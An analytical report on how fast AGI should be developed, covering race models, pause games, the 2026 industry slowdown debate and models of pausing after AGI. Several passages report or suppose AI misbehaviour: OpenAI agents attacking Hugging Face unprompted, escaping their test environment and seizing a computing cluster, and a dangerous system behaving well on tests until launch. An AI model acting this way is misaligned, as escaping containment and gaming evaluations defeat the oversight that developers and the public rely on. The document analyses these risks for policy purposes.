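Discounting people merely because they live later is hard to defend. At a discount rate of 1% a year, someone in 1026 would have given a person alive today about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of a contemporary. The chance that future people will never exist is a better reason to give them less weight, but the background risk already accounts for some of that chance.

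Someone who holds the person-affecting view would reject the whole calculation, because on that view nobody suffers a loss by never being born. The view would still count future people who will be born whatever happens to AGI, but there would be hardly any of them. As Bostrom notes, any large change in the course of events affects which sperm fertilise which eggs, so different AGI dates would lead to different people being born.

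In 2003 Bostrom considered what this view would imply if no living person could expect to see the colonised universe. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives, a loss he thought comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk of extinction would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else. But he thought it unreasonable to give less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive would live to see the colonised universe. Those people might gain an enormous amount, so both speed and safety would matter a great deal to them. He developed this idea in his later models.

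People who are unsure which view is right could give some weight to each, but if they simply added up life-years, the result would depend almost entirely on the impersonal view, even if that view had only a trillionth of the weight. With 10²³ people alive at a time for a billion years, one percentage point less risk is worth 10³⁰ life-years, while giving everyone now alive another 1,400 years is worth only about 10¹³.

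Anyone who finds this absurd has to limit how much weight they give to the number of people affected. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that limit might put the best wait between the 9½ to 21 years calculated for existing people and the 39 years in Binder's example.

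## How competition changes speed and total spending

The best dates in the last two sections were worked out as if somebody could choose when AGI arrives. In practice, several developers each choose how fast to go, and any of them may lose to a rival by waiting. So they can all end up rushing towards an earlier date than any of them would pick if they decided together.

### A race between two developers

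Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms competing to develop an innovation that rewards only the first to finish. The firms don't know how much work the innovation will take. A firm that spends more is more likely to finish in any given year, but another firm may still finish first.

Loury's firms pay for their research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, had them pay year by year until somebody wins. Apart from any fixed starting cost, a firm's expected profit is then

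(V × h − x) ÷ (a + h + r)

Here V is the prize, x is the firm's yearly spending, h is the yearly success rate that this spending buys, a is its rivals' combined success rate, and r is the discount rate. A larger a lowers the firm's profit because a rival is more likely to succeed first.

In an invented example, two developers compete for a $600 billion prize, and the discount rate is 5%. A developer that spends $10 billion a year has a success rate of 10% a year. Doubling that rate takes four times the spending, so a 20% rate costs $40 billion a year.

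If one owner ran both laboratories, it would spend $10 billion a year on each, and AGI would arrive after five years on average. Each laboratory would contribute $200 billion of expected profit. But if the laboratories belong to different firms, either firm can raise its expected profit to $229 billion by spending about $34 billion a year while the other still spends $10 billion. The other firm's expected profit then falls to $149 billion. Both firms have this incentive, and each has reason to change its spending until both spend about $46 billion a year.

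| | One laboratory | One owner, two laboratories | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending per laboratory | $17 billion | $10 billion | $46 billion |
| Average time to AGI | 7.7 years | 5 years | 2.3 years |
| Expected total spending up to arrival | $130 billion | $100 billion | $214 billion |
| Combined expected profit | $340 billion | $400 billion | $346 billion |

Competition more than halves the time to AGI, but it doubles total spending and reduces the two firms' expected profit by $54 billion. Each firm overspends because it ignores how its spending lowers its rival's chance of winning.

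When more rivals join, each firm in Loury's model spends less, because it has to pay in advance for a smaller chance of winning, although the field as a whole still finishes sooner. In Lee and Wilde's model, where firms pay as they go, each firm spends more. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they build data centres in advance but pay researchers as they go. In both models, if the number of firms is fixed, each spends more than is best for them jointly.

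### When racing corrects underinvestment

A race can still be good for society, because the winner's prize is usually smaller than what the innovation is worth to everyone. A developer that can't charge for most of AGI's benefits has too little reason to hurry, and the fear of losing partly makes up for that.

In the example, the rivals' pace is best for society if AGI is worth about $2.25 trillion to everyone, of which the winner keeps about 27%. Even two racing developers go too slowly if the winner would keep a smaller share, and they go too fast if it would keep a larger one. If the winner would keep all of the value, the single owner's five-year plan is best.

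The prize for winning can also exceed the value the winner adds to society. If the second developer would have launched a similar AGI three months later, society gains only three months of earlier access from the first developer's win. The winner may keep the loser's customers for years, but most of that prize is a transfer from one company to another. Developers that spend billions to win it are wasting money from society's point of view, even if AGI is enormously valuable. This seems to describe competition between the leading American developers, which are usually only a few months apart.

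These models count only money. If hurrying also makes AGI more dangerous, the best pace for society is slower than they suggest.

### How rivals change the risk taken

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much safety developers would give up to win a race to build AI. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works equals that team's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

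A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds. With an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and μ is 2. If one team cuts its safety from 100% to 90%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. But a tenth of its wins would now end in disaster, which roughly cancels that gain, so it has no reason to make the cut. With five such teams, the same cut still adds about five percentage points to a team's chance of winning, but the added danger offsets only about two of them, because the team wins just a fifth of the time. All five teams therefore cut their safety to 40%, where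 the chance of a disaster is 60%.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these results when μ is 2:

| Chance of a disaster | Two teams, enmity ½ | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity ½ | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

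The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because they can tell when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead.

Adding rivals can make a disaster less likely. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. If μ is 5 and enmity is ½, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1.3%. A μ that high means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, which may not be true of AI.

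Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology or merging projects. They are more cautious about secrecy, which lowers the risk in most of their cases but makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Their model has no dates or budgets, so it can show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk but not how large the risk is. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than defeat by its most hated rival.

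### When a state would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that last assumption. Most of them work at KU Leuven, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

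A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control costs both states C. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

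For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

When the states are unequal and the leader would win 88% of the time, the leader should pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4. The weaker state responds to that pause by racing to overtake the leader, unless C is above 3.6, in which case it pauses too.

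A smaller advantage from winning and greater uncertainty both make pausing more attractive. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states to 0.8 and 2.2.

The word "pause" is misleading because a state that pauses in this model can still win and then build superintelligence with no risk. A real moratorium would deny both states the benefits while it lasted, so they would need a stronger reason to accept one. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state decides only once, but real states could start cautiously and race later. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control comes mostly from opinion polls, open letters and summits between 2023 and 2025, and they acknowledge that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy.

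### The slowdown debate of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make their systems safer. Under the waiting rule for people now alive, at the world's actual death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. If Amodei is even roughly right, the delay would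 easily meet that threshold.

He said he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that those countries' governments seek agreement with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

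President Trump refused to join them. Later that month, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that he had ruled out holding the industry back. But his administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord recommended steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators.

Two developers then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards the rules he wanted Congress to pass. It had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November until January, to align the model better and protect it from theft.

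Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the plan, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. It also reports that Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November. So the September endorsements did not produce an industry-wide slowdown, although Amodei had never asked companies to stop training or releasing models altogether.

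### What a pause costs

The two-firm race gives a rough estimate of what a developer loses by pausing. If one firm stops for six weeks while the other carries on, its expected profit falls by about 3%, or $5.2 billion. If both agree to stop, each loses only about 0.6%, or $1 billion, because their profits come later but neither falls behind. A firm that pauses alone and has to keep paying for idle staff and chips loses about $10 billion.

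A real developer can reduce this cost by giving people and chips other work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, moved dozens of engineers to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei says the smaller experiments make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time.

How much a developer loses by delaying also depends on the size of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

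Outsiders have little evidence of how much companies lost through these pauses. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had warned investors in October that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

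But Anthropic kept selling its existing products and released two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the training delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay was harmless. Tech Trenches also notes that nobody outside the company can check the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends.

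Customers lose less when only one developer pauses, because they can buy from another. In the two-firm example, a six-week pause delays AGI by about three weeks on average if one developer pauses, and by the full six if both do. In either case, customers can keep using the models already on sale, so at first they lose only the improvement they would have had.

That improvement would matter a great deal to some people. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

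### Slowing alone, by agreement or not at all

People who favour slowing down unilaterally think that somebody has to go first. Amodei calls his version a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are affordable and others copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says these companies then take much more interest in those practices. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field.

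In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this is a bad bargain. He argues that Anthropic draws others into both races and that even its own safety standards are far too low for superintelligence.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a much larger step. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Roussel and colleagues' model gives this plan some support, since a leader's pause can persuade a weaker rival to pause too, but only if the rival is afraid enough of losing control. Otherwise the rival uses the pause to catch up.

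Others would slow down only as part of an agreement, or at least doubt that slowing alone would achieve much. One commenter on the employees' statement wrote that pacing works only if it is international. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. It proposes that developers pass each new capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, and it has begun publishing a measure of its models' progress to help define those thresholds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a race usually becomes more dangerous when developers know more about their rivals' capabilities, so publishing such figures could increase the danger if developers don't reach the agreement the figures are meant to support.

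An agreement also faces practical obstacles. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's help, and governments would need a way to check whether China was complying.

Opponents of slowing down worry that rivals would gain from it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after campaigners called for a ban.

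Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects instead that Amodei's plan would let officials shut AI down without specifying who would control those officials, according to Freedom Bunker. He also expects large developers with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Amodei shares part of the worry about China. He considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, and because he thinks developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, since that would remove the first reason.

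Much of this disagreement depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so American developers could lose all of it if they alone slowed down for a year or two. Some of the lead would probably survive, though, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. Lifland thinks making superintelligence very safe would take many years, far longer than any lead. If he is right, the United States could not gain enough time by itself, however much its companies were willing to pay.

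## When in the process a delay is worth most

A developer that wants more time can either slow its work toward AGI or build AGI quickly and then wait before deploying it. People now alive lose about as much from a month of delay in either case, but the gain in safety may be very different.

### A fast approach and a slow finish

The waiting rule for people alive today assumed that safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate. In a later model, Bostrom drops that assumption and divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is first available, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before wide deployment.

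During Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which design will lead to AGI. Once AGI exists, they can run it in confinement, look for failures, and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects progress to be rapid at first, then slower as the easier problems run out. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

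At these rates, the first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk almost in half. Phase 1 research that reduced it by 5% a year would take nearly 13 years to do as much.

The table shows the best pause when the risk falls by 5% a year in both Phase 1 and the third stage of the pause. It includes the same 3% discounting, better life after AGI and moderate risk aversion as the earlier calculations.

| AGI available | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
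|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Eleven of the sixteen entries are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the times when the assumed stages end, so the precise lengths mean little. The general advice to pause while progress is fast and launch when it slows is more reliable.

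Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. If AGI would otherwise take ten years, the best launch dates change as follows.

| Best launch, in years from now | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 lasts ten years | 10.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Phase 1 can be shorter | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that Phase 1 is hard to change in practice, because its length depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition.

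The case for hurrying through Phase 1 is weaker than the case for pausing afterwards. If the risk is 50% today, getting AGI now and pausing for 1.3 years lowers the risk at launch to 26%. Taking ten years over Phase 1 and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers it to 16%. The first plan comes out ahead in the model largely because the model uses an exaggerated death rate. With the real death rate, the two plans are about equally good, and without discounting, the slower one is better.

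### Whether the pause would happen and work

Hurrying is also risky because the pause may not happen. The table shows the risk at launch under the same assumptions, starting from a risk of 50% today.

| Risk at launch | No pause | Pause of 3.6 months | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| AGI in ten years | 30% | 21% | 16% |

Between AGI now and AGI in ten years, Bostrom's formulas favour the earlier date if the 1.3-year pause is certain and the later date if there will be no pause. The two dates break even when the chance of getting the pause is about 60%. Someone who expects competition or politics to prevent the pause should therefore prefer the later date, even with the exaggerated death rate.

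Developers often delay releases, but a company that uses an unreleased system to build the next one is hardly pausing development. Fist and Khan of the think tank IFP, in a guest post on Noahpinion in August 2026, also warn that a long gap between the models a company uses itself and those available to the public could give it a large advantage over everyone else in hacking or persuasion. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a leading model for research is closer to the modeled pause, though much shorter.

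Studying a finished system may also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased models, and according to Fist and Khan they had broken out of their test environment and taken over one of the company's computing clusters. In Bostrom's model, though, catastrophe can happen only at launch. If each month of study also carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, then with AGI available now and a 50% initial risk, the chance of surviving both the study and the launch would be 63% whether the pause lasted 3.6 months or 1.3 years.

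Rivals also limit how long a pause can last. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind is one in which the leader pauses only while it is ahead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months would cover the first stage of rapid progress and little of the second. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might exempt the military or become permanent. He also suggests a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

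The assumption that safety research speeds up when AGI arrives is the hardest to test, since nobody has had an AGI to study. With a 50% risk today and AGI ten years away, the best pause would be 1.3 years under this assumption, but zero if the risk kept falling at only 5% a year after AGI arrived.

Gan gives a reason to do more safety work before that point. In Gan's model, some danger builds up each month and some comes with each gain in capability. A safety discovery reduces all the danger that follows it, so it protects against much more if researchers make it early. Slowing down gives them more time to learn but also adds months in which danger builds up.

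A developer might also improve safety without a delay. In Gan's scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51% and keeps every capability on schedule. Customers lose about two months' worth of service. Among the plans tested with the same loss of service, the best one that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These figures are as uncertain as the rest of the scenario, but they suggest comparing any delay with simply moving chips to safety research.

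### Letting test results decide

In another version, Bostrom assumes that the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 40% risk at the time of the test has a 40% chance of failing it.

If AGI is available now, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has dropped from 50% to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore a rule for deciding after each result whether to launch or keep working.

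Bostrom compares this rule with the best fixed pause. The first two cases in the table differ in how fast the risk falls in the third stage of the pause.

| AGI available | Average pause: fixed | With tests | Average risk at launch: fixed | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 5% a year in the third stage | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Now, 10% a year in the third stage | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
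| In ten years, 5% a year | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |

Testing can lengthen or shorten the average pause. In the first case, the pause averages 1.4 years for a system whose risk starts at 1% and 8.9 years for one whose risk starts at 99%, while a fixed pause is the same length for both.

The overall gains are small, at 3.6%, 3.0% and 0.4% of expected value, partly because the tests are weak. A system with a constant 10% risk is only about 1.8 times as likely to pass five tests in a row as one with a 20% risk. Real tests could be better, or worse if a dangerous system recognised them and behaved well until launch. The rule is also useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

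### Hardware overhang

A pause in training doesn't necessarily stop chip production. Hardware overhang is the computing power that accumulates during a pause and lets capability jump when training resumes.

Suppose that without a pause, training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective computation grows 15-fold. Governments then stop all large training runs for three years. During the pause, developers' computing power triples each year because customers still want to use existing models, and small experiments still double algorithmic efficiency each year. The first large run after the pause can use 27 times as much computation with methods eight times as efficient, a 216-fold increase in effective computation.

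Without the pause, developers would have made the same gain in about two years. The three-year pause has therefore delayed that capability by only about one year, and two years of progress arrive at once. Bostrom worries that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument for hurrying in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for AI to improve slowly from then on, partly because less spare computing power would have accumulated. This is in tension with OpenAI's later plans for enormous data centres, because buying more chips makes a future overhang larger. Fist and Khan report that by July 2026 Altman was saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

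One reply to the overhang argument is that a ban on large training runs would remove a major reason to buy chips. Hardware progress depends partly on that demand, so chip production would slow too. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year during the pause and efficiency 1.3-fold, the jump when the pause ended would be about sevenfold, which is less than an ordinary year's progress. The pause would then delay that capability by more than two years. This reply is stronger for long pauses, because factories already under construction would probably open anyway.

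Cheaper computing also makes a long pause harder to enforce. If the cost of a training run falls 3.9-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $17 million after three years. If half of that fall is induced and stops during the pause, the run will still cost only about $130 million. Many more organisations could afford such a run in violation of the pause. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody can control it.

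Computing power would also accumulate during a pause after AGI. If it tripled each year, a developer that waited 1.3 years could run about four times as many copies of the AGI at launch. But the developer could start with a few copies and gradually add more, which would avoid a sudden change as long as rivals did the same.

### Waiting to learn

Time can also reveal whether a technology is harmful, even if nobody makes it safer. Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth $10 billion a year for ten years. Otherwise it does $30 billion of harm a year over the same period.

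| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | $20 billion |
| Adopt now, but stop after a year if it is harmful | $74 billion |
| Wait a year and find out before adopting | $72 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | $18 billion |

Adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting a year is better still if the choice is irreversible and people will learn the answer within the year. If they can reverse the choice, they do slightly better by starting at once.

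Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have harmful uses. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch. If the harm appears, some sectors that have switched can't go back. As long as it doesn't appear, people become more confident that it never will. If μ is the probability that the technology is harmful and λ is the yearly rate at which a hidden harm would show itself, then

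yearly change in μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and a hidden harm takes 20 years on average to appear. If no harm appears, μ falls to about 13% after ten years and 3% after forty. When a harm does appear, half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what those sectors produce. It is then best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

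A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it does grows with its abilities. Also, when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

Part of the delay also comes from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. By the paper's formula, no sector should switch for the first 18 years in the slower-growing case, or the first nine in the faster-growing one. An AGI that outperformed people from the start would be worth using sooner.

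Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. They warn that their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, one of which is that people learn about harm at the same rate however widely they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans objects that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms from real use, because the harms then come to light sooner.

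A limited trial might satisfy both sides. In the earlier example, if only use reveals the harm, trying the technology in a tenth of the economy for a year is worth about $67 billion, even when that tenth can never go back. Waiting without a trial is worth only $18 billion. A trial would suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice or lost jobs. It offers little protection against an AGI that could escape from its first data centre, since even the smallest trial would put everyone at risk.

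### Choosing between an early, a late and a conditional delay

Bostrom's rates allow a rough comparison of the value of a year's delay at different points in the process. The first three rows of the table assume a 50% risk today and a ten-year approach followed by a pause, with the risk falling by 5% a year outside the two fast stages.

| Delay | What it buys | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
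| An extra year before AGI | 0.8 percentage points less risk at launch | Chips accumulate; people tire of pausing before it matters |
| The first year after AGI | 13 points less | Rivals catch up; the system escapes during study |
| An extra year after a 1.3-year pause | 0.8 points less | The pause becomes permanent |
| A delay that depends on test results | More time for dangerous systems, less for safe ones | Tests mislead; leaders ignore them |

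At the real death rate, a year of delay must lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. An extra year before AGI just about qualifies, since it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points. But if only one year of delay is possible, pausing for the first year after AGI is about sixteen times as valuable as waiting a year before it. If that later pause is unlikely to happen, the early delay is the only one left, and it lowers the risk by about 1.5 points instead of 0.8.

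*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) suggests a way to combine the two. It models a company that learns about a technology by expanding it and by letting time pass, and that may care less about the harm than society does. The regulator caps how much the company can expand the technology in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives. The company may always go slower than the cap, which helps society if the company has private reasons for caution. No other rule in the model has a better worst-case guarantee. With finitely many levels of technology, this is also the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

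Such a limit could both slow the approach to AGI and prevent a jump after a pause. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator that can see how far the company has expanded and stop it from going further, and no government can yet do this reliably for AI developers in other countries.

Fist and Khan therefore recommend preparing now for a slowdown that may never be needed, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. They can't rule out that automated AI research will one day produce capability jumps as large as that of Anthropic's Mythos every week, or even every day. Governments would then have no time to negotiate after a failed test, so they would need to agree beforehand on which results require a pause and who can order it.
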